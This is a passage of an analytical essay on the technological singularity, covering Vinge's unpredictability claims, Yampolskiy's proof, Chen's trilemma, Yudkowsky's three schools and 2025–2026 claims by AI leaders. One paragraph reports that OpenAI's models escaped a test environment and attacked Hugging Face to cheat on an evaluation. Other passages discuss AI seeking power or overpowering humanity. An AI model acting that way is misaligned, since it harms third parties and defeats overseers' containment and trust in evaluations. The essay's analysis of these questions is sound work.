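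Damien Sullivan gave a more technical version of the argument in the same debate. He argued that many people can follow the steps of any computer program, given enough time and paper, and in that sense can compute whatever any computer can. He compared the gap between humans and superhumans to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he thought only faith supported belief in minds that far above ours.

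Sullivan's computers are a good comparison, but they help forecasters less than he might have hoped. The larger machine has 4,096 times as much memory. With enough external storage, the smaller one could run the same programs, but it might take years to do a calculation that the larger one finishes in a minute. Its answer could still help people understand the result, but would arrive long after the event it was meant to predict. Hanson's and Sullivan's arguments therefore make it likely that people could eventually understand a superintelligence's actions, but don't show that people could anticipate them.

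Conversely, Finney, another participant, observed that insects predict some human behaviour without understanding any of it. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom want to catch them. Fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for thousands of years. An insect's model of a human contains little more than "possible threat", but that much is often correct. Finney inferred that people might likewise draw a few simple, correct conclusions about beings whose thoughts were far beyond their understanding.

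That seems right, but the insects' success is less reassuring than it looks. Natural selection fitted their instincts to large animals over many generations, as individuals with bad models died. People would have no such history with superintelligence. The instincts also fail against anything new. A butterfly that flies away from a net can do nothing about a farmer who ploughs up its meadow, and ploughing kills far more butterflies than nets do. Someone can therefore predict a few things about a more capable being and still miss the one that matters most.

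### Vinge's partial retreat

Vinge was answering criticisms like these in the 1998 debate when he settled on the phrase "qualitatively less understandable". He remarked that most people he had talked to before doubted that anyone could build a human-level machine, whereas this group mainly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but he still considered what he called the mild form of his claim very credible. In that form, the claim was that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable.

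He also described a superhuman that people could largely understand. Most of what goes on in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be small. A superhuman might be organised the same way. The decision-maker at the top would be no deeper than a person, but it would receive advice from an enormously more capable unconscious. It would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said he had found such level-headed pictures increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

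Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and wondered why he still liked to use the word. But Vinge said in the same reply that his intuition still supported the strong version, and he returned to it in later interviews. He told Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban reports that Vinge said in 2008 that he leaned towards the event-horizon view more than most people did, and gave the goldfish as his reason. In 2011 he told Ottinger that the consequences were "essentially unknowable". So people who quote Vinge for the strong claim are quoting him correctly, but he defended only the weak one when critics pressed him.

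In the 2012 interview, Vinge also agreed that people who enhanced their own minds could understand the world they were helping to make. A friend who worked in robotics had told him that the future would not be unintelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he intended to ride it. On this view, the limit applies to people as they are now, including anyone who has to make forecasts today, but not to everyone who will be alive at the time.

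### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vinge first met the problem as a novelist. *Vinge law* gives his rule that an author can't write a realistic character who is much smarter than the author, because knowing how such a character would think requires being that smart. He advised writers to keep superhuman characters out of sight, or to bring them in only after some catastrophe has reduced them to a human level. The rule explains much of the "opaque wall" that he and his fellow writers felt. A forecaster may only need to predict the outcome, without the words and decisions that a novelist has to supply for a character.

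Vingean uncertainty is being unable to predict a smarter agent's exact actions while being able to predict their outcome. The standard example is chess. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and play as well as it does. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, but can still be confident that it will win.

The Elo rating system shows how confident. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

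E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a lead of 800 points, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Points lost in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |

As the gap in skill between two players grows, the result becomes more certain, but the weaker player gets no better at predicting the stronger player's moves. This unpredictability differs from that of random play. A program that picked its moves at random would also be hard to predict move by move, but nobody would expect it to beat a competent opponent.

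A spectator can also fail to predict a chess game exactly and still predict most of it. Many moves, such as recapturing a piece, are easy to foresee. Suppose the spectator has a 95% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's 40 moves. If the guesses are independent, the spectator has only a 13% chance of guessing all 40. On average the spectator guesses 38 correctly, though the two missed moves may well be the ones that decide the game.

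### When nobody knows the goal

The prediction that Deep Blue will win relies on knowing that it is trying to win. A spectator might instead think the stronger player is equally likely to want to win or to lose, perhaps because of a bribe. If a player who wants to lose always manages it, the stronger player's expected score with an 800-point lead is half of 0.99, or just under 0.50. With a 400-point lead it is about 0.45. The spectator still knows that the stronger player will probably get the result it wants, but doesn't know which result that is, so the skill that made the outcome nearly certain before is now almost no help in predicting it.

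Even then, an observer may be able to predict some of the means an agent will use, because agents with different final goals often need the same means. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes an example from Arbital, a website about AI alignment. If explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that its builders were highly intelligent and that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for. But people would mostly want to know whether a superintelligence's goals were compatible with human survival, and the efficiency of its cables would not help them find out.

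Chess is also an unusually favourable case because its rules are fixed and known. A player who loses to Deep Blue can go over the game and see that each move was legal. In the wider world, a smarter agent might succeed by means that its opponents had not imagined and would not understand even if they glimpsed them. Arbital calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. Such surprises are more likely in domains we understand less well, such as human psychology.

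How an agent achieves its goal also matters more outside chess. A chess player who wants to win doesn't care which pieces are lost. If someone asks a superintelligence to end a disease, we might predict that it will succeed without knowing whether it will find a cure or isolate every patient for life. Yampolskiy makes this point when he says that most paths to a desirable state of the world are themselves undesirable.

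Knowing the contestants' goals also doesn't help when they are evenly matched. If two equally able superintelligences wanted opposite things, the rating formula would give each an expected score of 0.5, the same as for two equally rated beginners. A forecaster could then predict neither the moves nor the result. Under Vingean uncertainty, a forecaster can therefore predict the outcome only if they know what a superintelligence wants and expect it to face no equal.

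### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess argument into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. He says this holds even for someone who knows the system's final goals.

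The proof works only if "accurately" means that the person gets every decision right, or at least every decision in which the superior intelligence makes a difference. A child can predict a superintelligence's answer to two plus two without being superintelligent. The proof also assumes that people make their predictions with their own minds. A person with a copy of the system's program could in principle run it on the same inputs and read off each decision in advance, as long as the copy ran faster than the original. We would not say that this made the person as smart as the system.

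The proof is sound within these limits, and Yampolskiy claims less for it than his paper's title might suggest. He uses "unpredictability" to mean an inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take, and he says that better-than-random prediction remains possible. He compares this to predicting an ordinary physical process without knowing what each atom is doing. He also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some simulated systems are predictable on a large scale even though nobody can work out their details without running them step by step. The proof therefore supports weak unpredictability at most.

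Defining the singularity as a limit on prediction doesn't single out a future event. Yampolskiy notes that Deep Blue's makers did not know which moves it would choose, only that it would try to win. By this definition, a singularity in chess had happened by 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, yet people still make useful predictions about chess and other subjects. An AI system can also be unpredictable without being smarter than people, because it may try strategies that humans tend to overlook. So failing to predict a system's actions is poor evidence that it is superintelligent.

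Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, although people can still strive for safer AI. His proof alone doesn't establish this, because it is possible to guarantee something about a system's behaviour without predicting what the system will do. For example, the designers of a chess program can ensure that it never makes an illegal move by having it choose from a list of legal ones, even if they can't predict its choices. Software engineers sometimes prove more complicated guarantees in a similar way. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy also cites, shows that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will show a given kind of behaviour. It doesn't rule out deciding this for a particular program, especially one designed to be easy to check.

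In practice, nobody has a list of harmless real-world actions as complete as the list of legal moves in chess. Sending an email is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous, and telling the difference can require predicting what the recipient will do. Yampolskiy's pessimism about perfect safety may therefore be justified, but the reason is the world's complexity, which isn't part of his proof.

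### Popper and the growth of knowledge

An older argument for a limit on prediction does not depend on superhuman minds. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history. But nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least to the extent that it depends on such discoveries.

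Popper was arguing against thinkers who believed they had found laws of historical development, and he didn't reject prediction in general. Economists can still predict what will happen under certain conditions, and astronomers can predict eclipses. People can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. For decades, engineers correctly expected Moore's law to hold, though they couldn't have described the inventions that would sustain it. As in Vingean uncertainty, they could predict the outcome but not the steps.

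Popper's argument covers every future in which people learn something important, so it can't single out a singularity. Yampolskiy quotes the observation that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth. A thousand years of accumulated knowledge made the twentieth century unforeseeable, without any improvement in the human brain. Popper also thought that his argument applied to any scientific predictor, human or machine, trying to predict its own future results. If so, a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either, and the limit would move with each new generation of minds instead of lying at one point in history.

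An intelligence explosion would change how soon people reach the limit. Hanson made this point after Vinge's partial retreat. He said most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, if they survive and keep improving their technology. Vinge's claim was radical because it put a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson therefore saw the dispute as one about timing, and Vinge had offered little analysis to support his view of the timing.

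Suppose that forecasters can make useful predictions about technology only as far ahead as it takes to make ten years' worth of discoveries at today's pace. If AI systems began to make that many discoveries every year, the same forecasters could predict only one year ahead. This would be true even if they were as skilled as before and people could understand every discovery. Anything that didn't depend on the discoveries, such as the date of the next eclipse, would remain as predictable as before.

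This version of unpredictability follows from fast progress, so it is only as likely as the fast progress is. As discovery sped up, the forecasters' horizon would shrink gradually, from ten years to nine and then to eight, and no particular date would separate a knowable world from an unknowable one. Hanson had similarly described the future as a fog of possibilities that thickens with distance, rather than a wall, and he thought that new kinds of minds might make the fog somewhat thicker.

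## One concept or several

At least two senses of "singularity" are connected, because fast progress makes the future harder to predict. This causal link doesn't make them one concept. Some writers have looked for a core that all the senses share, while others think the concept should be abandoned.

### The trilemma

Chen (2023), in *A Trilemma for the Singularitarian*, argues for dropping it. He is answering people who believe that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon, and that we should act now to make it beneficial or at least harmless. His argument runs:

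1. The concept has a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense at all.
2. If it is literal, the singularity is a mathematical artefact that appears in theory but probably never in nature.
3. If it is metaphorical, the data underdetermine the hypothesis that a singularity will happen, meaning that they fit a rival hypothesis equally well.
4. If it has no sense, claims about the singularity are meaningless.
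5. So the singularity is an artefact, or the data underdetermine the hypothesis, or the claims are meaningless.

Chen concludes that researchers should stop using the concept, a position called eliminativism. The first four steps imply the fifth, but eliminativism follows only if each of the three outcomes is a good reason to drop the concept.

Chen illustrates the literal reading with water circling a drain. In a simple model the water's speed is c/r, where r is the distance from the center and c depends on how fast the water was turning before it began to drain. Halving the distance doubles the speed, and at the center the formula divides by zero. No water moves infinitely fast, so the infinity is an artefact of the model. But the whirlpool is real, and water does speed up as it nears the drain.

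Chalmers holds a similar view of the singularity, which Chen calls "quasi-literal". Suppose a machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor does the same in half the time. As in Solomonoff's example, the process would reach infinity after four years, in this case infinite speed and intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would prevent this, but thinks something close to it would still be important. Ten generations would end a day and a half short of the four years, with machines 1,024 times as fast as the first one and, if such ratios make sense, 2.6 times as intelligent.

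Chen replies that Chalmers either means the infinity, which won't occur, or is speaking metaphorically. This doesn't refute Chalmers, because "a thousand times as fast within four years" is a finite, literal claim that could be true or false. Chen could stretch "metaphorical" to cover every finite claim, but then his case against Chalmers would rest entirely on underdetermination.

A metaphorical name can also refer to something literal. "Glass ceiling" is a metaphor, but researchers can test whether employers promote women less often than equally qualified men.

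As evidence of underdetermination, Chen cites Modis's point that a logistic curve fits the same data as an exponential one. This is a good objection to a forecast but not to a concept. A jury that can't tell whether a death was murder or an accident needs more evidence, but it must already know what murder is to be undecided about it. Similarly, "singularity" must have a definite enough meaning for the data to leave open whether one will happen.

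Underdetermination would count against the concept if no possible evidence could show whether it applied, as with the horoscope's "significant change". But exponential and logistic curves eventually separate, so later data can show which one fits.

Chen also argues that the metaphorical version is probably false, because he thinks a natural law makes all growth logistic. The law describes species competing for limited resources and may not apply to technology. Even if it does, it implies only that growth has a ceiling. If that ceiling is far above human ability, logistic growth could still produce superintelligence.

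Chen's objections to the metaphorical reading are mostly objections to Kurzweil's extrapolation of past acceleration. He says an equally influential alternative is hard to imagine, but Good's argument is one, and it doesn't depend on extending a trend. Chen discusses that argument under the literal reading, although Good concluded only that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The charge of nonsense has the least support. False claims and unproven claims both have meanings, so Chen's objections to the literal and metaphorical readings imply that neither is nonsense. He adds that claims containing a nonsensical notion can't be falsified and are therefore pseudoscience. But a forecast that some machine will far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work by the end of 2045 would be falsified if no such machine existed by then.

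These replies don't refute a more modest eliminativism. Chen accepts that superhuman machines might exist and that people can plan for advanced AI without believing in a singularity, so he would lose little by dropping the word and might prevent some mistakes. For example, Kurzweil describes technological growth as exponential, but Chen points out that the curve that best fits Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in 2029.

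### Eden's shared core

Eden thinks the word "singularity" is worth keeping. He concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity.

Eden's definition is specific enough that someone can reject part of it. The physicist Eric Chaisson thinks that a single physical quantity, based on the flow of energy through a system, traces an accelerating evolution from galaxies to living things to aeroplanes. He accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but denies that there will be a discontinuity. He argues that superintelligence would be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier steps towards complexity. Eden treats this as a powerful argument against the singularity rather than a version of it.

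It also excludes some accounts he presumably wants to keep. Eden calls von Neumann's remark the canonical definition, but the remark doesn't mention superintelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, Potapov (2018) treats the singularity as a series of transitions to new levels of control, such as the emergence of reflexes, thought and culture, with each interval shorter than the last. He says this concept doesn't depend on superhuman AI. Eden could reply that such accounts aren't careful, but if an account has to include superintelligence to count as careful, it is trivial that all careful accounts include it.

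The three features are also loosely defined. Acceleration may refer to intelligence, economic output or the computing power a dollar buys, depending on the author. Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean both a turning point in history and a point past which nobody can foresee events. These are different, because people can foresee what follows some turning points. A couple expecting their first child, for example, know roughly how their life is about to change.

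Still, the features might belong together as the symptoms of a disease do. Doctors treat the fever, cough and rash of measles as one illness because one virus causes them all, and an intelligence explosion could be a similar common cause. If machines improved themselves faster and faster, they would become superintelligent, and the world would probably become much harder to predict. This is the best argument for a single concept, but it works only if the claims are fairly modest.

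### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) shows why. He divides thinking about the singularity into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
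| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could predict a superhuman one, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and superintelligence follows quickly |

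The strong version of the intelligence explosion resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.9 further improvements on average, the process dies out after a total of about ten, including the first. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first improvement produces about 117 new ones.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If such AI arrives in 2029, a forecaster who assumes one doubling every two years would count 35 doublings by 2099 and expect chips to have about 34 billion times as many transistors as in 2029.

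Anyone who believes that the future is absolutely unpredictable after 2029 has to reject this figure. From then on, superhuman minds design the chips and decide whether to make chips at all. If nobody can predict anything about those decisions, nobody has more reason to expect a 34-billion-fold increase than a 34-fold one. Giving the forecast a wide margin of error wouldn't remove the contradiction, because even a rough estimate for 2099 requires some knowledge of what happens after 2029.

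The forecaster could avoid the contradiction by making no predictions beyond 2029, which would mean dropping the dated forecasts for the rest of the century. The remaining claim, that superhuman machines will arrive in 2029 and nobody can know what happens next, is consistent.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion also rejects the 2099 forecast, but because they think it is far too slow. If machine engineers doubled the number of transistors every month, the 35 doublings would take less than three years. This person still claims to know something about the world after 2029, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out.

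The core claims don't conflict in these ways because they are less exact. A person can believe that change is accelerating, that smarter minds would add to the acceleration, and that the result would be strange. One of these claims can make another more likely, but they don't mean the same thing. Yudkowsky calls the schools "logically distinct" and complains about people who mash them into "Singularity paste".

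### Hanson's wide definition

Hanson complained in 1998 that hardly any two people agreed on what the singularity was, and later proposed his own definition. His *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and dizzyingly rapid change, and by this definition at least two have already happened.

Hanson estimates that the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution world output has come to double about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. If the next jump were of similar size, output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson gives a range of a week to a month, but for output to double every week, growth would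 have to become almost 800 times faster.

Chen compares Hanson to Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who decides that "glory" means "a nice knockdown argument." Chen asks why Hanson doesn't just say "a departure from earlier trends" if that is all he means.

The comparison is unfair in one respect. Humpty Dumpty's listener can't know what he means until he explains, whereas Hanson states his definition and applies it consistently. The definition also limits what counts as a singularity. Hanson says that fire, writing, computers and plastics don't qualify, because none of them changed the basic rate of growth.

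The definition becomes much looser when he goes further back. He suggests, while calling it very speculative, that animal brains may have grown in an earlier era, and the universe itself in one before that. This changes which quantity is growing, and someone free to choose a new quantity for each era can find departures from trend almost anywhere. Chen is also right that the word "singularity" is likely to confuse readers. Someone who learns that there have already been two singularities may take this as evidence that superintelligence is coming, even though neither involved superintelligence.

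Yudkowsky criticizes an even weaker definition, from an old FAQ, that defines the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Any process that speeds up and later slows down has such a time. A singularity of this kind is almost guaranteed, but we can learn almost nothing about the future from knowing that it will happen.

### Hard cases

We can compare the definitions by applying them to cases with only some features of a singularity. One is the Industrial Revolution. Another is a century of steady improvement that ends with superintelligent machines. A third is an economy that doubles every month for reasons economists understand well. Hanson argues that such growth wouldn't require superintelligence, because machines that only matched people at most mental tasks could be copied far faster than people can raise and educate children.

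The fourth is a baffling world with no superintelligence in it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes one way this could happen. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI exists, a disruption Jedlička calls a "social singularity". If investors, voters and governments all reacted to the AI they expected, and to one another's reactions, the result could be very hard to foresee even if nobody ever built the AI.

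The table adds an intelligence explosion that eventually levels off, for comparison.

| Case | Infinite at a finite date | Intelligence explosion | Limit on prediction | Eden's three features | Hanson's wide definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | No | No | Weak | No | Yes |
| Superintelligence over a century | No | No | Weak | Unclear | No |
| Very fast, well-understood growth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
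| Baffling world without superintelligence | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Explosion that levels off | No | Yes | Weak | Yes | Probably |

No two columns match, so each definition picks out a different set of events. The mathematical sense doesn't apply even to the explosion, which is the event most authors would be most likely to call a singularity.

Superintelligence that takes a century to develop is the hardest case to fit into a single concept of the singularity. It includes what Vinge called the essence of the singularity, but involves no explosion and no departure from trend. It is unclear whether it meets Eden's definition, because he allows a discontinuity to last for decades and doesn't say whether steady exponential growth counts as acceleration. Yet someone who fears what superintelligent machines might do has reason to fear them however slowly they arrive.

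A word can cover several types of thing without being ambiguous. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes three types of intelligence explosion, depending on whether AI needs to improve only its software, chip technology as well, or chip production too. These differ in cause and probably in speed, but they are all intelligence explosions in the same sense, just as forest fires and kitchen fires are both fires. The mathematical sense of "singularity" and the sense of a limit on prediction are not two types of one thing, because the first describes a growth formula and the second describes what people can know. "The singularity" is therefore several concepts, connected by the fact that an intelligence explosion would be an example, or nearly an example, of most of them.

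### Claims that it has begun

Since 2025, leading figures in AI have said the singularity is near or already here. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out that they use the word for different positions. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", which implies it hasn't happened yet. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived. But according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

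What would make "it has begun" true depends on the definition.

| Definition | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite at a finite date | Rounds of improvement are getting shorter fast enough for their total length to be finite, while the gains add up without bound | No round can be shorter than some fixed time |
| Intelligence explosion | AI keeps accelerating AI research without more staff or chips | The acceleration depends on adding staff or chips |
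| Limit on prediction | Forecasts that used to be reliable now fail | Forecasters do as well as before, equally far ahead |
| Eden's three features | Superintelligence exists, progress is accelerating and history has reached a turning point | Any of these is missing |
| Hanson's wide definition | World output has begun to double in months | It still takes many years |

A short trend in release dates can misleadingly suggest a singularity in the mathematical sense. Shivam reports that 444 days separated the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4. The company's next leading model came 186 days later, and another followed 73 days after that. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within about seven more weeks. Instead, the gap in 2026 has averaged about 60 days. Even a real trend in release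 dates would be weak evidence about capability, since companies choose when to release a model and what to call it.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." If he meant that the future had become unpredictable, he contradicted himself in the same essay. He forecast AI systems with novel insights in 2026, said useful robots may arrive in 2027, and wrote that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

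Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, takes the event horizon to be the point when AI begins to improve itself. This fits the essay better, because Altman says that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI. He calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and admits that it isn't the same as an AI system rewriting its own code without human help. On this reading, his claim is true but weak, because engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and that need not count as an explosion.

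In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) sets a higher standard by requiring a system to keep improving itself without continuing human intervention. He argues that no system has met this standard. AlphaEvolve, for example, can propose and test changes to algorithms, including some used to train its underlying language model, but it improves components under human direction. Klainerman compares this to chemists who can make some of the ingredients of a living cell but can't assemble one that sustains itself. The comparison describes the gap well but doesn't show how hard the gap is to close. He also asks how optimization could produce wholly new scientific theories. An intelligence explosion might not need such theories, at least at first, if ordinary engineering improvements sped up the next round of improvements enough.

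"Event horizon" can also mean a point of no return. LaPresse (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, used it this way in January, when he said that "we have entered the technological singularity". Whether he is right depends on whether governments or companies can still stop superintelligence from arriving. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, says that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" but don't, mainly because of greed. He may be right about today's systems, but shutting them off wouldn't necessarily stop every company and country from building new ones. Bostrom points out that someone who falls into a black hole notices nothing special at the event horizon. If the comparison holds, we may be unable to tell whether we have passed the point of no return.

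Altman went further on a podcast in July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also described AI as advancing along an exponential curve with no single defining moment. His earlier essay says that such a curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but that was equally true in 1976. Altman would have to name some level of capability or rate of progress before anyone could check whether we are in the singularity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that Altman believes the claim, because a month earlier Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028.

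The podcast came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. James Barrat, who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman because he thought the attack showed that AI had slipped from human control. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an analyst, Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the models weren't setting their own goals or sustaining themselves, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Both men were arguing about control, which isn't part of any definition in the table. A system could escape its owners without ever improving itself, or go through an intelligence explosion while still doing exactly what they wanted.

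Musk has placed the singularity at several times. In February 2025 he said that "we are on the event horizon" (quoted in Klainerman). In January 2026 he said that we had entered the singularity, but a month later he called a social network for AI agents its beginning, as Ma reports in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (2026). That summer he said that we were in it, and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes his reason: "AI is already superhuman at many things." That isn't enough for superintelligence, because pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and Deep Blue was superhuman at chess.

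Musk's claim of 22 November 2026 is more definite. Two days after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. Whether he was right depends on whether some system far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if correct, would be an extraordinary achievement in one area. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that Musk didn't say which model he meant or present specific evidence.

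The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. This shows that AI lacks an ability most people have, but driving is only partly intellectual work, so Musk could accept the point and keep his claim. Bostrom's complaint from the summer, that current AI can't keep learning, is harder to answer. He compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". If that is still true of the model Musk had in mind, the model would fall short in any intellectual work that takes months of experience to do well.

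## Which claims about machine capabilities depend on a singularity

If researchers should stop using the concept of a singularity, as Chen argues, forecasts of what AI will do after one are worthless only if nobody can restate them without the word. Strictly speaking, the sun only appears to rise, because the Earth turns. "The sun will rise at 6:40 tomorrow" is still a useful forecast, since anyone can restate it as a claim about when the sun will come into view.

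### Restating claims without the word

One common claim is that the singularity will bring a century of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this forecast in different words in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect that once AI can do the work of human researchers, ten years will probably bring as much new technology as a hundred years would at the pace of the last century. They illustrate this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then takes place in late 1925, people walk on the moon less than four years later, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Technological progress has no agreed unit, so some cases would be borderline, but a decade that changed no more than the 2010s did would clearly show the forecast to be false.

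"The singularity will arrive by 2045" could mean that a superintelligence will exist by then, that AI will have sped up its own development enormously, or that world output will be doubling every few months. Each of these forecasts is definite enough to check, but someone could believe one and reject the others, so the original claim can't be checked until its author specifies which is meant.

Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that the change would be "a throwing away of all the previous rules". This claim fails the test because leaving out the word "singularity" doesn't clarify which rules he means. The claim is false if they include the laws of physics, but if a few rules of economics are enough, the Industrial Revolution may already have met the description.

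A claim that passes the test has a definite meaning, but it may still be false. Restating it without the word "singularity" may also reveal that the argument for it doesn't work. For example, someone might argue, "Technology is accelerating, so the singularity is near. After the singularity, machines will run the world. So machines will soon run the world." Restated, the premises are that technology will soon be advancing very fast, and that machines will run the world once there is a superintelligence. The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that fast progress will produce a superintelligence. It is still a definite forecast, but anyone who believes it needs another reason.

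### Explosion, superintelligence or neither

Claims that pass the test differ in what would have to happen for them to come true.

| Claim | Needs an intelligence explosion? | Needs superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A small lead in AI becomes a decisive one | Usually | No |
| A century of technology arrives in a decade | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| AI defeats most diseases within ten years of matching top scientists | No | Nearly |
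| AI overpowers humanity | No | Probably |
| AI does most software work | No | No |
| AI greatly changes the labour market | No | No |

The claim about a decisive lead comes from Chan and colleagues, who warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest advantage in military research into an overwhelming one. To see why acceleration matters, suppose that two projects both double the efficiency of their AI every 4.5 months and that one is three months ahead. Its AI stays about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. Now suppose that both go through the same intelligence explosion, three months apart, and each then progresses ten times as fast. The leader is still three months ahead, but three months now bring as much progress as thirty did before, so its AI is about 100 times as efficient. A gap this large could open before either project had a superintelligence. But it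 might not last, since capabilities can spread to rivals, as Chan and colleagues note.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade without an intelligence explosion. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing just as AI matches human researchers, and AI's work on its own software never becomes self-sustaining. The efficiency of AI still improves 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power available to run it doubles each year. Together, these multiply the total research effort of AI systems about ten million times over ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century's progress in a decade would take only a 600-fold increase, even after allowing for ideas that get harder to find and researchers who duplicate one another's work.

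The increase could fall short by a factor of 10,000 and still be large enough. But the scenario assumes that efficiency keeps improving for a decade after training runs stop growing, which is uncertain because some software improvements help mainly in large runs. It also assumes that more thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this shortage by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, but they assume that figure rather than derive it. Their scenario shows that disproving an intelligence explosion wouldn't disprove the forecast, though the forecast would still depend on these uncertain assumptions.

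In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, imagines a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could defeat most diseases in five to ten years. He counts those years from when the system exists, so the forecast depends on what the system can do, not on how quickly it was built. He rejects "the Singularity", by which he means a transformation of the world within seconds or days. He expects AI to help create better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because other things will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve.

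The fear that AI will overpower humanity doesn't depend on an explosion either, because a superintelligence could be dangerous however slowly it arrived. But it does depend on the superintelligence having both the inclination and the capacity to dominate everyone else. Nielsen remarked in the 1998 debate that very intelligent beings may have neither, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. One reply is that a machine might seek power as a means to whatever other goal it has.

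A catastrophe may not require superintelligence. Luuk argues this with the example of leaders of ordinary ability who inherited autocratic states. They did enormous harm without understanding economics, public health or engineering, because they controlled the army, the budget and the officials. An AI system of ordinary intelligence could be dangerous for the same reason if people gave it enough control.

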